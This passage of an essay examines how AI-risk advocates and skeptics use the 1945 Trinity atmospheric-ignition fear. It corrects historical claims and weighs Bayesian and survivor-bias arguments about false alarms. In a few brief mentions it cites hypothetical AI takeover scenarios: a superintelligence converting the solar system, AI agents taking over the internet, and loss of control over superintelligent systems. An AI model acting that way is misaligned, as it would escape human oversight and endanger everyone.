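According to the same comment, Ellsberg contrasts this with Germany, where the scientists discussed the danger with Hitler and he said no to the bomb. Albert Speer's memoir, published a quarter of a century after the war, doesn't support the claim that Hitler refused. Speer recalls that Hitler was unhappy about the danger but joked that scientists might some day "set the globe on fire". Ball writes that the German project lapsed because the physicists doubted they could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and the money went to rockets instead. Still, if Speer remembered correctly,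 Hitler heard a garbled account of the danger from one of his ministers, while there is no evidence that Roosevelt or Truman heard about it.

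## How do people worried about AI use the episode?

Advocates have cited atmospheric ignition for 25 years, and they draw two opposing lessons from it. One is that the physicists acted responsibly by doing the calculation before the test, and AI developers should do the same. The other is that the physicists set off the bomb without knowing whether it would end the world, much as AI developers are pressing on today. These lessons depend on different claims about what the physicists believed on July 16, 1945, and the record fits one of those claims much better.

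### A story without a source

When Yudkowsky went looking for a reputable account in May 2001, he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit. He put his question to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped that technology would free humans from aging and other natural limits. Besides the odds of three in a million, Yudkowsky had collected four claims about who had worried and who had settled the matter. Each is a distorted version of something that happened:

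| Claim in circulation in 2001 | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Fermi raised the fear. | Teller raised it. Fermi had suggested igniting deuterium in 1941 and offered the bets before Trinity. |
| Teller raised it about a fusion bomb. | It grew out of his plan for a fusion bomb, but Bethe remembered him asking about an atomic bomb in air. |
| Bethe proved before the test that ignition was impossible. | Bethe made a quick estimate in 1942 that convinced him. |
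| Konopinski proved it after the test. | He was first author of LA-602 in 1946, but he had worked on the problem before the test too. |

In the replies, one member recommended Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and imagined physicists announcing at the last minute that the blast was "highly unlikely" to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky, who didn't own the book, asked whether the calculation had come before or after the test. Clark wrote that Bethe had proved ignition "only extremely unlikely". Bethe described his 1942 estimate to Horgan in similar terms, though in 1976 he had insisted that ignition was impossible.

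Another message in the thread passed on a story from Emilio Segrè, an Italian physicist who worked at Los Alamos. Segrè reportedly said that Oppenheimer ordered him and his colleague Bruno Rossi to calculate the danger, and that they found Fermi had already done his own calculation. If this is true, there were two more calculations that nobody can now read. But the story is second-hand, and Segrè may have been talking about a different problem, because his description mentions neutron density, which has almost nothing to do with a nitrogen fire.

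Then Jordan Dimov, a member of another futurist mailing list, found LA-602 on the Los Alamos website. On June 4, Yudkowsky sent the Extropians the link in his message *Fwd* (2001). He called the report "Teller's original paper", although Konopinski is its first author and it dates from the year after the test. So the group had the main technical document within five days of the question. Later advocates mostly relied on Buck's article or Compton's memoir, or named no source.

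The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the story part of the theory of existential risk. Bostrom (2002) wrote that the "first manmade existential risk was the inaugural detonation of an atomic bomb". He counted it as a risk even though ignition was physically impossible, because people have to act on what they know at the time. He then listed ways the world could end suddenly, roughly in order of how likely he thought they were, starting with the deliberate misuse of tiny self-copying machines, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in, and a badly programmed superintelligence. His example of such a superintelligence was a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator to do it.

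Bostrom treated the test as the first time people had to deal with a danger they couldn't approach by trial and error. They would have to foresee it, and accept the burden of preventing it, without ever having seen an example. He neither praised nor blamed the physicists. His history is accurate as far as it goes, since he claimed only that there was "some concern" at the time. Later advocates wanted to claim more, and most of the mistakes come from those stronger claims.

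### Calculating first

In a 2008 blog post called "LA-602 vs. RHIC Review", Yudkowsky used LA-602 as a model of how to assess a danger. He compared it with the Brookhaven report on whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider could destroy the Earth. He thought Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had taken the danger seriously, while the Brookhaven group had written something closer to public relations.

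Yudkowsky was struck by how the 1946 report ends. He complained that scientists now "can't admit a single particle of uncertain danger" if they want to keep their funding. Frank Wilczek, the physicist whose letter had brought up strangelets, was reportedly put on Brookhaven's panel "to pay the wages of his sin". Yudkowsky concluded that people could get a fair assessment of such a danger only if the project was secret, the report was written for other scientists, and the public had to wait fifty years to read it.

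When a commenter asked why anyone should investigate every doomsday idea, Yudkowsky answered that both the bomb and the collider were over the threshold for a careful analysis "just to be sure". He added, "Not prohibition, analysis". This is probably the clearest short statement of the responsible way to use the story. People can accept it without supporting a ban or believing that the danger is likely.

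As part of this contrast, Yudkowsky quoted the 1946 report as ending with a "distinct possibility" that some other mode of burning might keep going. The surviving scan is hard to read, and other people have read the word as "distant", which nearly reverses the meaning. "Distant" fits better with the conclusion, on the same page, that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. The report is still franker than Brookhaven's, because it calls for more work and acknowledges the lack of experiments, but it may express less worry than Yudkowsky thought.

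His argument for secrecy is weaker. One commenter suggested that the three physicists who wrote LA-602 were free to admit doubts because a military project would be funded whatever they wrote. Another pointed out that a secret assessment lets a secret committee decide which risks everyone else will run. The same commenter thought we were lucky that the physicists weren't committed to seeing the bomb tests go ahead. That is wrong about Teller, who wanted a far bigger bomb than the one the Army had tested. LA-602 also dates from 1946, after Trinity, so the test did not depend on it.

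The later history also counts against secrecy. Brookhaven's group dropped its most reassuring wording because Kent, an outsider, could read the first version and object. The study that came closest to doing the further work called for in LA-602 appeared only in 1979, six years after the government declassified the report. Secrecy may have helped the three physicists be candid with each other, but it also kept almost everyone who might have found a mistake from checking the calculations.

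Like Yudkowsky, Jason Matheny wanted risks assessed in advance, but he used the physicists as a warning. When he directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, he told the news site Axios a "little-known story" about Trinity, which the center reprinted. He wrote that some physicists feared the test would ignite the atmosphere, and that the calculations showing it couldn't were done "only after the Trinity Test". "We should do better", he concluded, and he wanted careful risk assessments before the use of technologies such as AI in missile-warning systems and gene editing of dangerous viruses and bacteria.

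The participants contradict Matheny about the order of events. Bethe and Teller both described conclusions that the theorists had reached before the test, and Conant had already heard that the matter was closed. Matheny may have relied on the date of LA-602, the only full calculation publicly available today, which was written after the test.

He also reported that "by one account" Fermi put the chance of ignition as high as 10 percent. He named no source, and the claim is hard to reconcile with what we know about Fermi. A 10 percent chance would have been about 33,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, and Bethe was sure that Fermi didn't believe in the danger at all. Fermi's bets don't show what he thought, because he could offer any odds on the end of the world and never have to pay if it happened. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction,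 because there would be no chance of getting paid.

The ten percent figure may come from a different conversation. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten percent, and Rabi answered that ten percent isn't remote if we may die of it. Someone could easily have moved that exchange to Trinity, but this is a guess. Advocates should leave the figure out until someone produces a source for the Trinity version.

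Matheny's advice doesn't depend on his account of the history. If anything, the correction strengthens his case, because the physicists did roughly what he was asking for. He could have cited the episode as a precedent, which would have been harder to dismiss than a complaint that nobody had bothered to check.

The newest calls for calculation are also loose with the historical details. In 2025, PC Gamer and other outlets reported Max Tegmark's proposal that AI companies calculate the chance of losing control of superintelligent AI, likening this to Compton's calculations before the bomb test. There is no sign that Compton did any of those calculations himself.

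### Limits on risk

Harlan Stewart took a more careful approach in a December 2023 essay for AI Impacts. He gathered five cases in which scientists asked whether their own work might end the world: the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another), the Brookhaven collider, sending messages to possible extraterrestrials, and AI. He wanted to know who made the decisions and how much risk they accepted.

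Stewart found that the limits scientists had named on acceptable risk were usually tiny. Buck reported Compton's limit as three in a million. The highest Stewart found was from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that he might accept a risk of up to 2 percent from AI if it would answer all of humanity's greatest questions. That is almost 7,000 times Compton's figure, and Stewart calculated that it amounts to about 160 million expected deaths. In a survey of AI researchers that Stewart cites, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was between 5 and 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question.

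This use of the episode is fairer than most, because it compares what people say about AI with the risk someone was apparently willing to accept in 1942, and doesn't assume the physicists were reckless. Its weak point is Compton's number, which comes only from Buck. But the comparison still works without the number, using the rule in Compton's memoir, which required a firm conclusion that the catastrophe could not happen. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance has not reached that conclusion about AI.

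Stewart may also give the wartime process too much credit when he writes that a small number of scientists and government officials probably assessed the risk and decided how to handle it. Officials did ask about the risk, but there is no record that any of them accepted it, or even that anyone presented it to them as a risk to accept.

The recombinant DNA case in the same essay is a better example of restraint than Trinity. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues talked him out of it, and in 1974 a committee that he led asked biologists everywhere to halt certain experiments. They complied even though many disagreed. In 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with guidelines. The biologists had no theory for estimating the risk, so they stopped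 until they had agreed on precautions.

The physicists never stopped, but their situation differed from Berg's. Only a detonation could ignite the atmosphere, so they could keep designing a bomb for three years while they checked, without adding to that danger. The danger Berg worried about began when someone made the altered bacteria. Advocates of a pause in AI development have more to learn from Asilomar than from Los Alamos, unless they can show that the dangerous step in AI comes as late as a detonation and is as easy to identify.

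### Going ahead anyway

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord dates the start of humanity's most dangerous period to the Trinity test and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten. He mainly objects that the physicists' record of predictions, which includes the surprise at Castle Bravo, was too poor to stake the future on. He also quotes Compton's demand for a firm conclusion, which makes the decision to go ahead look more careful.

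Other writers have used the quotation less carefully. The anti-nuclear campaigner LaForge (2025), in *Trinity Bomb Test*, cites Ord for Compton's demand in an article arguing that the scientists "took the ultimate gamble" with all life on Earth, although the demand would have forbidden such a gamble. His article is about nuclear weapons, not AI, but it shows how the episode comes to be told as a gamble. He describes Oppenheimer as telling Compton about the apocalyptic risk of "the test". That conversation took place in July 1942, when the physicists had barely begun to think about a design and had no test planned. Leaving out the three years in between makes the alarm of 1942 appear to lead straight to the explosion.

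An entry in a 2022 contest for short arguments about AI safety, written to persuade policymakers, has the same gap. Its author wrote that before Trinity, several physicists "thought the single explosion would destroy the world", and that they set off the device despite disagreeing about the calculations. The author asked whether we might be "sleepwalking into catastrophe" with bioengineering or AI.

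No surviving document or recollection shows that any physicist believed the test *would* destroy the world. Teller, Compton and Oppenheimer, all named in the entry, took the possibility seriously in 1942. By 1945 Oppenheimer had long been satisfied that ignition wouldn't happen, if Bethe is right, and Teller had put his name to the same conclusion. Teller's letter to Fermi gives the claim about uncertainty some support, but he was writing about how solid the reasons for a conclusion had been. The entry turns this into a group of people who expected the end of the world and went ahead anyway. That version is more frightening, but a policymaker who checked it would have reason to distrust the rest of the argument.

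Christopher Nolan's *Oppenheimer* brought the story to a far larger audience in 2023. In the film, Bethe finds the mistake in Teller's alarming calculation well before the test. But people remember the later, undocumented exchange between Oppenheimer and Groves on the eve of Trinity more. Because Groves asks about the danger at the last minute, the question still seems open, and he appears to accept a small remaining risk on behalf of everyone else.

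Nolan also had Oppenheimer consult Albert Einstein instead of Compton, and returned to the calculation in the final scene. Oppenheimer reminds Einstein of their fear that they might start a chain reaction that would destroy the world, and says he believes they did, meaning the nuclear arms race. The scene works very well as drama, and it leaves viewers with the sense that the physicists' worry was justified. Nolan himself encouraged the comparison with AI by telling interviewers that leading AI researchers were calling the present their "Oppenheimer moment".

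A physicist's blog post mixes the film with the older legend. In *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI*, Singham (2025) recalls the film's Oppenheimer telling Groves that Compton had calculated a chance of less than three in a million. Oppenheimer gives no number in that scene. The figure comes from Buck's account, and Singham knows the history well enough to explain later in the post that parts of that account are doubtful.

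Singham also corrects a newspaper report on Tegmark, which said that Compton approved the test after finding odds of slightly less than one in three million. The reporter may have copied the mistake from the addendum to Horgan's interview with Bethe, where it appears in nearly the same words. Singham says that Tegmark's own paper, by Engels and colleagues, has the right figure, but the figure there is wrong too.

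### Zhao and the race with China

In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, told the story as a gamble in a comment on "Pacing the Frontier", a petition about the speed of AI development. Zhao thought American laboratories could coordinate fairly easily and was more afraid of an arms race with China. Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and tested the bomb anyway, and that countries competing over AI might similarly take "terribly excessive safety risks".

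The physicists were worried that nitrogen in the air would undergo fusion. Saying oxygen instead of nitrogen changes the story, because it suggests an ordinary fire, which can't spread through the air when there is nothing in it to burn.

A correction posted online that August divided Zhao's story into three claims: the scientists knew about the danger, Oppenheimer told Groves that the chances were near zero, and they held the test without knowing whether everyone would die. The critic accepted only the first, called the second at best a dramatization and the third entirely false, and went through the calculation in LA-602 to show why.

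The critic is right that no one who had done the calculation is known to have doubted the result by July 1945. But "entirely false" goes a little too far, because it relies on a report the physicists wrote the following year, and we can't read what they had at the time. The people who made the decision were confident, some of them because they trusted Bethe and Konopinski.

Zhao's main point was about competition, and the history gives it mixed support. Fear of a German bomb pushed the physicists on in 1942, when they had not yet settled whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but the race with Germany was over by the day of the test. Compton also said he would have preferred Nazi rule to a chance of ending mankind, so at least by his own account there was a risk he would not take to win the race.

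Later weapons tests provide better evidence of haste. The Bravo designers were competing with the Soviet Union, and they harmed people by acting on a mistaken prediction. Although they did not endanger the whole world, their case is much closer to what Zhao was warning about than anything that happened at Trinity.

The critic ended up recommending that people working on AI adopt LA-602's policy of exaggerating the dangers wherever knowledge is doubtful. The exchange began with Trinity as an example of recklessness and ended with it as an example of caution, but neither writer said much about which of the two AI development resembles.

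### What the corrected story leaves advocates

The claim that the physicists calculated first remains largely accurate after the corrections. They noticed the danger within weeks of starting serious work on the bomb, three years before they had one to test, and they kept returning to the question until the answer no longer depended on their guesses about nitrogen. The claim that they gambled is fair only as a criticism of how they became confident. They had not measured the central reaction, had no independent reviewer, and consulted nobody outside the project.

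It matters that the calculation could have stopped the project. If it had shown that fusion would supply energy faster than hot air loses it, the physicists could not have argued around the result or fallen back on a smaller test. Oppenheimer seems to have understood this, because he crossed half the country to see Compton, the one colleague who could have halted the work, without waiting for a polished calculation. The evidence that Compton would have halted it is his own account, written more than a decade later. Stopping was also easier in the summer of 1942 than in 1945, when the government had spent about two billion dollars and thousands of people were waiting for the result. Nobody knows whether a bad answer would have stopped the project in 1945, because the physicists never got one.

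The episode is more useful to advocates as a contrast than as a parallel. Bethe went to the test certain that the atmosphere would not burn, for reasons he could write down and others could check. An AI developer who puts the chance of extinction at several percent and carries on therefore cannot cite Trinity as a precedent. Advocates who tell the story as a gamble weaken their own case, because they make it sound as though some of the twentieth century's most admired physicists accepted the same kind of risk and it turned out fine.

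## How do skeptics use it, and what does a fear that proved baseless show?

Some of the best physicists of the twentieth century feared that their invention might destroy the world, which the laws of physics had never allowed. Skeptics can argue that people should perhaps distrust similar fears about AI. Yet it is hard to find a prominent skeptic who has made this argument in print using the atomic bomb as the example. It appears mostly in comment threads, often anonymously. One commenter in an argument about AI remarked in passing that the people who worked on the ignition question eventually found out that they were all embarrassingly wrong.

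The clearest skeptical use of the episode in print is *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire. The writer praises the physicists because they took a frightening possibility seriously and "did the physics", and asks for the same discipline from people who warn about AI. The example is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had just written that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. The writer agrees that such possibilities deserve investigation, but wants evidence to match the size of the claim.

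Other writers mention the episode without arguing that it was a false alarm. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* (2023) opens with Fermi's bets and adds that Bethe had already found atmospheric ignition almost certainly impossible. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Torenberg imagines that a private company invented the bomb in 1945 and will let President Truman use it only on the company's terms. The company's memo on atmospheric ignition describes the likelihood as "not high enough to warrant shuttering the project".

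Torenberg's memo is fictional, but it repeats the popular idea that the physicists compared a probability with a limit, which no surviving calculation supports. His main concern is who should control a dangerous technology, and in his story the company has dealt with the ignition question before the argument starts. Teller had made a similar shift by October 1945, when he told Fermi that the danger of the hydrogen bomb "does not lie in physical nature but in human behavior".

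### The false-alarm argument

A careful skeptic could make a better case than the anonymous commenters do. Teller was a respected physicist, and Oppenheimer and Compton took his concern seriously. The ignition they feared was impossible, but people kept worrying about it after calculations had ruled it out. Conant briefly thought in 1945 that the sky was burning, officials in Washington kept asking about the risk, and Dudley raised it again in 1975, when physicists had known the answer for thirty years. So intelligent people can sincerely fear extinction for decades when there is nothing to be afraid of.

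Skeptics also cite other failed predictions of catastrophe. Michael Shermer, publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, refers to the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. The argument is that if experts have feared the end of the world many times and been wrong every time, an expert's fear is poor evidence, and people should discount the next one before looking at its details.

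Psychology also gives a reason to expect false alarms. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told the New York Times that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones (Broad and Metz, *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, 2026). People worry more about flying than driving, for example, although driving is more dangerous. AI is new, hard to understand and seemingly out of the public's control, so Hammitt would expect people to fear it whether or not it was dangerous.

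This explains the public's reaction better than the physicists'. Teller feared fusion because his equation left out the energy lost to radiation, not because fusion was unfamiliar, and his colleagues could find the mistake. Hammitt's point also implies that people can underrate other dangers once they get used to them, as they do with driving. Someone who uses an AI system every day may stop worrying for reasons unrelated to its safety.

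Besides citing the record of failed doomsday predictions, Shermer argues that AI has developed gradually over decades, which leaves plenty of time to build in safeguards. This is a claim about AI itself that people could check, and it could be false even if every earlier doomsday prediction had failed.

### What is on the list?

The argument depends on a list of past fears, which are a poor match for ignition because they were fears of mass death rather than extinction. CSIS cites a 1964 New Republic article announcing an age of famine, claims from the early 1970s that the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time.

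Some of these fears also had a real basis. The age of famine did not arrive, and the world now has about 8 billion people, but this was partly because plant breeders, many of them motivated by fear of famine, developed much more productive wheat and rice. The pandemic warning, made the year the Covid-19 pandemic began, came close to being right. CSIS counts 7 million deaths from Covid-19 over three years. The World Health Organization, which included deaths missing from official tallies, estimated about 15 million in 2020 and 2021 alone. It seems odd to cite that warning as evidence that warnings are worthless.

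Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) ranges more widely and includes a passage on the history of mining whose author asked whether people would mend their ways or "go with the Gadarene swine down the steep slope of perdition". This is a moral complaint that people make swords before plowshares, and no one could work out a date or a mechanism from it.

A fear can come to nothing for quite different reasons:

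- **The catastrophe was never possible.** Atmospheric ignition belongs here.
- **Somebody prevented it.** Before the year 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored dates with two-digit years. The date change then passed with little trouble, and many people concluded that the fear had been silly.
- **It remains possible but hasn't happened.** Broad and Metz report that a gallon of anthrax could in principle end human life if someone spread it suitably. No one has, and they credit deterrence with preventing some deliberate attacks.

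Only the cases where the disaster was impossible show that the people who raised the alarm were wrong about the danger. A list of false alarms that includes other cases makes experts look worse than they are. Successful prevention also hurts their record, since every disaster that someone prevents adds another apparent false alarm.

Skeptics also use the past to argue that engineers will make AI safe in the ordinary course of their work. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) finds skeptics repeatedly arguing that familiar patterns of innovation will continue with AI. It quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't speak of "building bridges that don't fall down", because any bridge is expected to stand up. But bridge builders learned a great deal from bridges that fell. The ignition question matters in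 this debate because it was one of the few engineering problems that nobody could solve by learning from failures.

The same survey records the objection that AI is unlike nuclear war because a country gains something by threatening its enemy with nuclear weapons, while an AI catastrophe would destroy whoever caused it. That may be a fair criticism of comparisons with the arms race, but it makes AI look more like atmospheric ignition, which would have killed the Americans along with everyone else. Ignition could never have served as a threat, so the physicists had every reason to want the true answer.

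### Was the fear a mistake?

In a 1991 interview with Horgan, Bethe laughed and called the whole idea "such absolute nonsense". Moments later he recalled that in 1942 he had "sat down and looked at the problem". He wouldn't have needed to do that if he had already known the idea was nonsense, and his calculation justified calling it that later.

Bostrom still counts Trinity as an existential risk because he includes subjective risk, which depends on what people know at the time. There was no objective risk, since the bomb could never have ignited the atmosphere, but in the summer of 1942 the physicists had to decide what to do before they knew that.

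Doctors often face this situation. Suppose a patient has a lump, and four out of five lumps like it are harmless. The doctor orders a biopsy, which shows that this one is harmless. The doctor was still right to order the test, and someone who later called the lump a false alarm would be judging the doctor by information that only the test provided.

Skeptics can reasonably reply that a long record can show whether someone worries too much, even though a single result can't. If a doctor sends a thousand patients for biopsies and every result comes back harmless, patients should stop trusting that doctor. This part of the false-alarm argument is sound, but it requires a record of how likely the experts thought each danger was.

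By that standard the physicists did well. Teller raised the possibility of ignition in 1942, and the surviving record doesn't include any probability he attached to it. Within weeks, or perhaps a little longer, the theorists had concluded that the air would not burn. That was their forecast on the morning of the test, and it was correct. A skeptic who counts the episode as a failed prediction is treating Teller's question as a forecast and ignoring the answer he and his colleagues gave.

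Current warnings about AI give numerical odds. In Nautilus' September 2026 article *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*, Evan Hubinger, head of alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, said about 50 percent, mostly because of what people do in the next few to ten years. The physicists who worked on ignition gave no such odds, so their record can't show that people who give a 10 percent chance of extinction exaggerate.

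Time might show it, but slowly. daveshap, in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, a blog post from 2025, points out that nobody adopted the six-month pause in AI research that an open letter had called for in March 2023, and that "nothing bad happened either". Suppose the risk is 10 percent over ten years and spread evenly. The chance of getting through any two years unharmed is then about 98 percent:

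0.9^(2/10) ≈ 0.98

Two years without a catastrophe are almost exactly what someone with Hubinger's estimate should expect, so they are very weak evidence against it. They would be strong evidence against a prediction of disaster by 2025, but the letter asked for a precaution and gave no date for a catastrophe.

Skeptics can fairly complain that warnings like Irving's are hard to test. Irving said he didn't expect to move his estimate below 10 percent or above 90 percent until humanity had either survived or not. That is honest, but it means no observation before then is likely to prove him wrong. Teller's fear was much easier to test, because Bethe could look for the mistake.

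### What surviving the test proved

People sometimes tell the story as though the Trinity test itself removed the fear, because the bomb exploded without igniting the atmosphere. This version suits skeptics because it suggests that the way to deal with such fears is to go ahead and see what happens. It also suits advocates who say that the physicists had only one dangerous test to get through, while AI developers keep running larger ones.

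The theorists learned almost nothing about ignition from the test. A physicist who put the chance of ignition at three in a million would already have given survival a probability of 0.999997, and surviving could only raise that to 1. Someone who put the chance of ignition at 10 percent would have learned more, but there is no good evidence that anybody at the site thought it was that high.

Surviving Trinity also showed little about the risk from bigger bombs. Castle Bravo, nine years later, was 600 times as powerful. If Trinity's outcome had been the only evidence, each increase in size would have been another test with everyone's lives at stake. People kept asking about ignition after Trinity, and they used LA-602 and the Oak Ridge measurements to answer the question.

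Ignition is therefore an unusual item for a list of failed prophecies. People know that most such prophecies failed because the predicted date passed. But Bethe said it was "absolutely clear" before the test that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and Conant's "once discussed" from 1945 supports him. Someone who had never heard whether the bomb went off could reach the same conclusion by reading LA-602 and the later measurements.

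### Lists that only survivors can write

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Any list of past extinction predictions will therefore show a zero percent success rate, however good or bad the people who made them were at spotting real dangers.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine a person who can't decide between two views of experts' extinction alarms and gives each an even chance. On one view, the alarms never come true. On the other, one in ten comes true if people go ahead anyway. People then go ahead despite five alarms, and nothing happens. If the pessimistic view is right, the chance of surviving all five is

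0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If the alarms never come true, survival is certain. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a belief, gives the optimistic view a new probability of

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.63

The skeptic seems to have gained something, since confidence that the alarms are worthless has gone from 50 to 63 percent.

Now suppose the person takes into account that only survivors can look at the list. Whichever view is right, the chance that a survivor finds five alarms and no extinction is 1. The same sum then gives

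0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

A list of extinction fears that proved baseless, however long, is no evidence that the next such fear is baseless, because no one would be alive to record one that came true.

Not everyone accepts the second calculation. The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen and finds that they have all missed. He could not have observed anything else, because he would be dead, but he would be foolish not to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, someone who was alive in 1942 and lived through every later alarm learned something by surviving. The case of someone born afterwards is less clear, and philosophers still argue about it.

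The dispute makes little difference to the size of the discount. Before any alarms, the person in the example gave the next one a 5 percent chance of being true, which is half of one in ten. After five false alarms, even the calculation that favors the skeptic lowers this to 3.7 percent:

0.37 × 0.1 ≈ 0.037

Also, only two of the five cases that AI Impacts gathered, the atomic bomb and the particle colliders, count as false alarms. One of the others is AI itself. Any reply to the messages sent to extraterrestrials could take centuries, so that alarm could still prove true. The recombinant DNA researchers didn't go ahead until they had agreed on precautions. With two false alarms instead of five, the chance that the next alarm is true falls only from 5 percent to 4.5 percent.

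The skeptic's argument is stronger against someone who started with a much higher estimate. If the pessimistic view had been that half of all alarms come true, five survivals would cut the chance that the next alarm is true from 25 percent to about 1.5 percent, provided survival counts as evidence. So the record might reasonably persuade people not to believe every expert who fears extinction, but it can't bring anyone's estimate close to Compton's limit of three in a million. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next alarm is true after n false ones. Reaching Compton's limit would take about 333,000 false alarms.

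For natural dangers, there is sometimes a way around the bias. In *Nature* in 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued that if catastrophes that wipe out planets were common, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before one had struck. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they calculated that such a catastrophe should strike a planet less than about once in a billion years. Their method works for dangers that have existed for billions of years, such as cosmic rays, but not for the first atomic bomb or the first superintelligent machine.

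### A false alarm that doesn't depend on survival

A skeptic can accept the point about survivor bias and still count ignition as a false alarm. Survivor bias is a problem when the only reason to call an alarm false is that people lived through it. We know ignition was impossible because hot air loses energy faster than nitrogen fusion can supply it, which would be true even if no one had ever exploded a bomb. So able experts did worry about an impossible catastrophe.

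This reply correctly refutes the claim that experts wouldn't fear extinction unless the fear had some basis. But it shows only that false alarms happen, not how common they are. Suppose someone visits a doctor's surviving patients and learns from a reliable blood test that one of them never had the fatal disease the doctor suspected. The doctor was wrong about that patient, but to find out how often the doctor is wrong, the visitor would also need to know about the patients who died.

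A list of alarms settled by analysis and experiment may be a fairer sample, because it doesn't suffer from survivor bias in the same way. People can survive to record the answer whether or not the alarm was justified. If Konopinski and Teller had found that nitrogen would burn, and the project had stopped, the physicists would have lived to report it.

Such a list includes successes. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet light. Measurements over Antarctica published in 1985 showed that ozone there was disappearing faster than they had expected, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases. Molina and Rowland were right about worldwide harm from a widely used technology, and although they had not predicted human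 extinction, neither had most of the people on the CSIS list.

If the colliders are included, where physicists' arguments and cosmic-ray evidence indicated safety, the fair sample has perhaps three cases, with one alarm confirmed. Which cases belong in the sample is debatable, and with so few, adding one would change the proportion a great deal. The sample supports neither the view that experts' alarms are never right nor the view that they usually are.

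A skeptic who wants to discount experts' fears has better evidence than past fears that proved baseless. The Economist reported in 2023 that superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate predictions, were more optimistic about the future than AI experts. Unlike a list of famous panics, their record includes both their successes and their mistakes. However, they earned it on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction. Their optimism is still a reason to doubt the highest estimates of the risk, and this argument doesn't depend on Teller's fear having been foolish.

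### Who owes the calculation?

Skeptics' more serious use of the episode is to demand a calculation for AI risk. Homeland Security News Wire is right that the size of a disaster is little guide to its probability, and that almost any precaution looks justified once a cost-benefit sum includes extinction. This happened to the sums for Compton's limit when AI Impacts counted people not yet born. The physicists avoided the problem by trying to find out whether the atmosphere could ignite at all.

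Critics of AI warnings often complain that there is no comparable calculation to examine. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* objects that the 2023 open letter on pausing AI had no clear argument and no analysis of trade-offs, only rhetorical questions. The complaint is partly fair. Other physicists could check the calculation behind Teller's claim that the air might burn, but outsiders can't check how Hubinger arrived at his estimate of the risk, which is more than 10 percent. The reason he gives is that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligent systems under control and isn't clearly on its way to one.

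But the opinion piece is slightly wrong that the physicists investigated "until the evidence could bear the weight of the decision". They had no measurement of how readily nitrogen nuclei react, and nobody outside the project checked their work. Someone who demanded extraordinary evidence of safety would not have been satisfied in July 1945.

The physicists also put the burden of proof on the claim that the bomb was safe. Teller's 1942 claim was extraordinary, and his evidence was a rough calculation with an important term missing. His colleagues could have asked him for better evidence, but Bethe, who was skeptical, did the next calculation himself. Later, wherever the theorists lacked knowledge, they assumed the more dangerous possibility. Compton likewise wrote in his memoir that they needed a firm conclusion that the air and sea were safe before anyone made the bombs.

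When an investigation ends without an answer, work should continue if people who raise an alarm must prove it, but stop under Compton's rule. The physicists got an answer, so they never had to choose between the two rules. Hubinger and Irving say that the question about AI is open and may stay open, so whether to continue depends almost entirely on which rule is used.

Asking for extraordinary evidence makes sense as a rule about what to believe, but it has an odd result as a rule about what to do. Nobody should be confident that AI will kill everyone just because an expert fears it. But in the summer of 1942, before Bethe had finished his estimate, there was no extraordinary evidence that the air would burn, so the rule would have allowed a physicist who had a bomb to detonate it. The opinion piece surely doesn't endorse that, since it praises the physicists for checking a hypothesis they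 couldn't yet rule out.

A skeptic's forecast needs support too. Bethe's confidence counted for more than Teller's alarm because Bethe could explain it. Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from an AI that escapes and kills millions, and that he worries much more about viruses. He may be right, but "very far away" is an estimate with no published workings, and someone relying on it to make decisions would want to know how he arrived at it.

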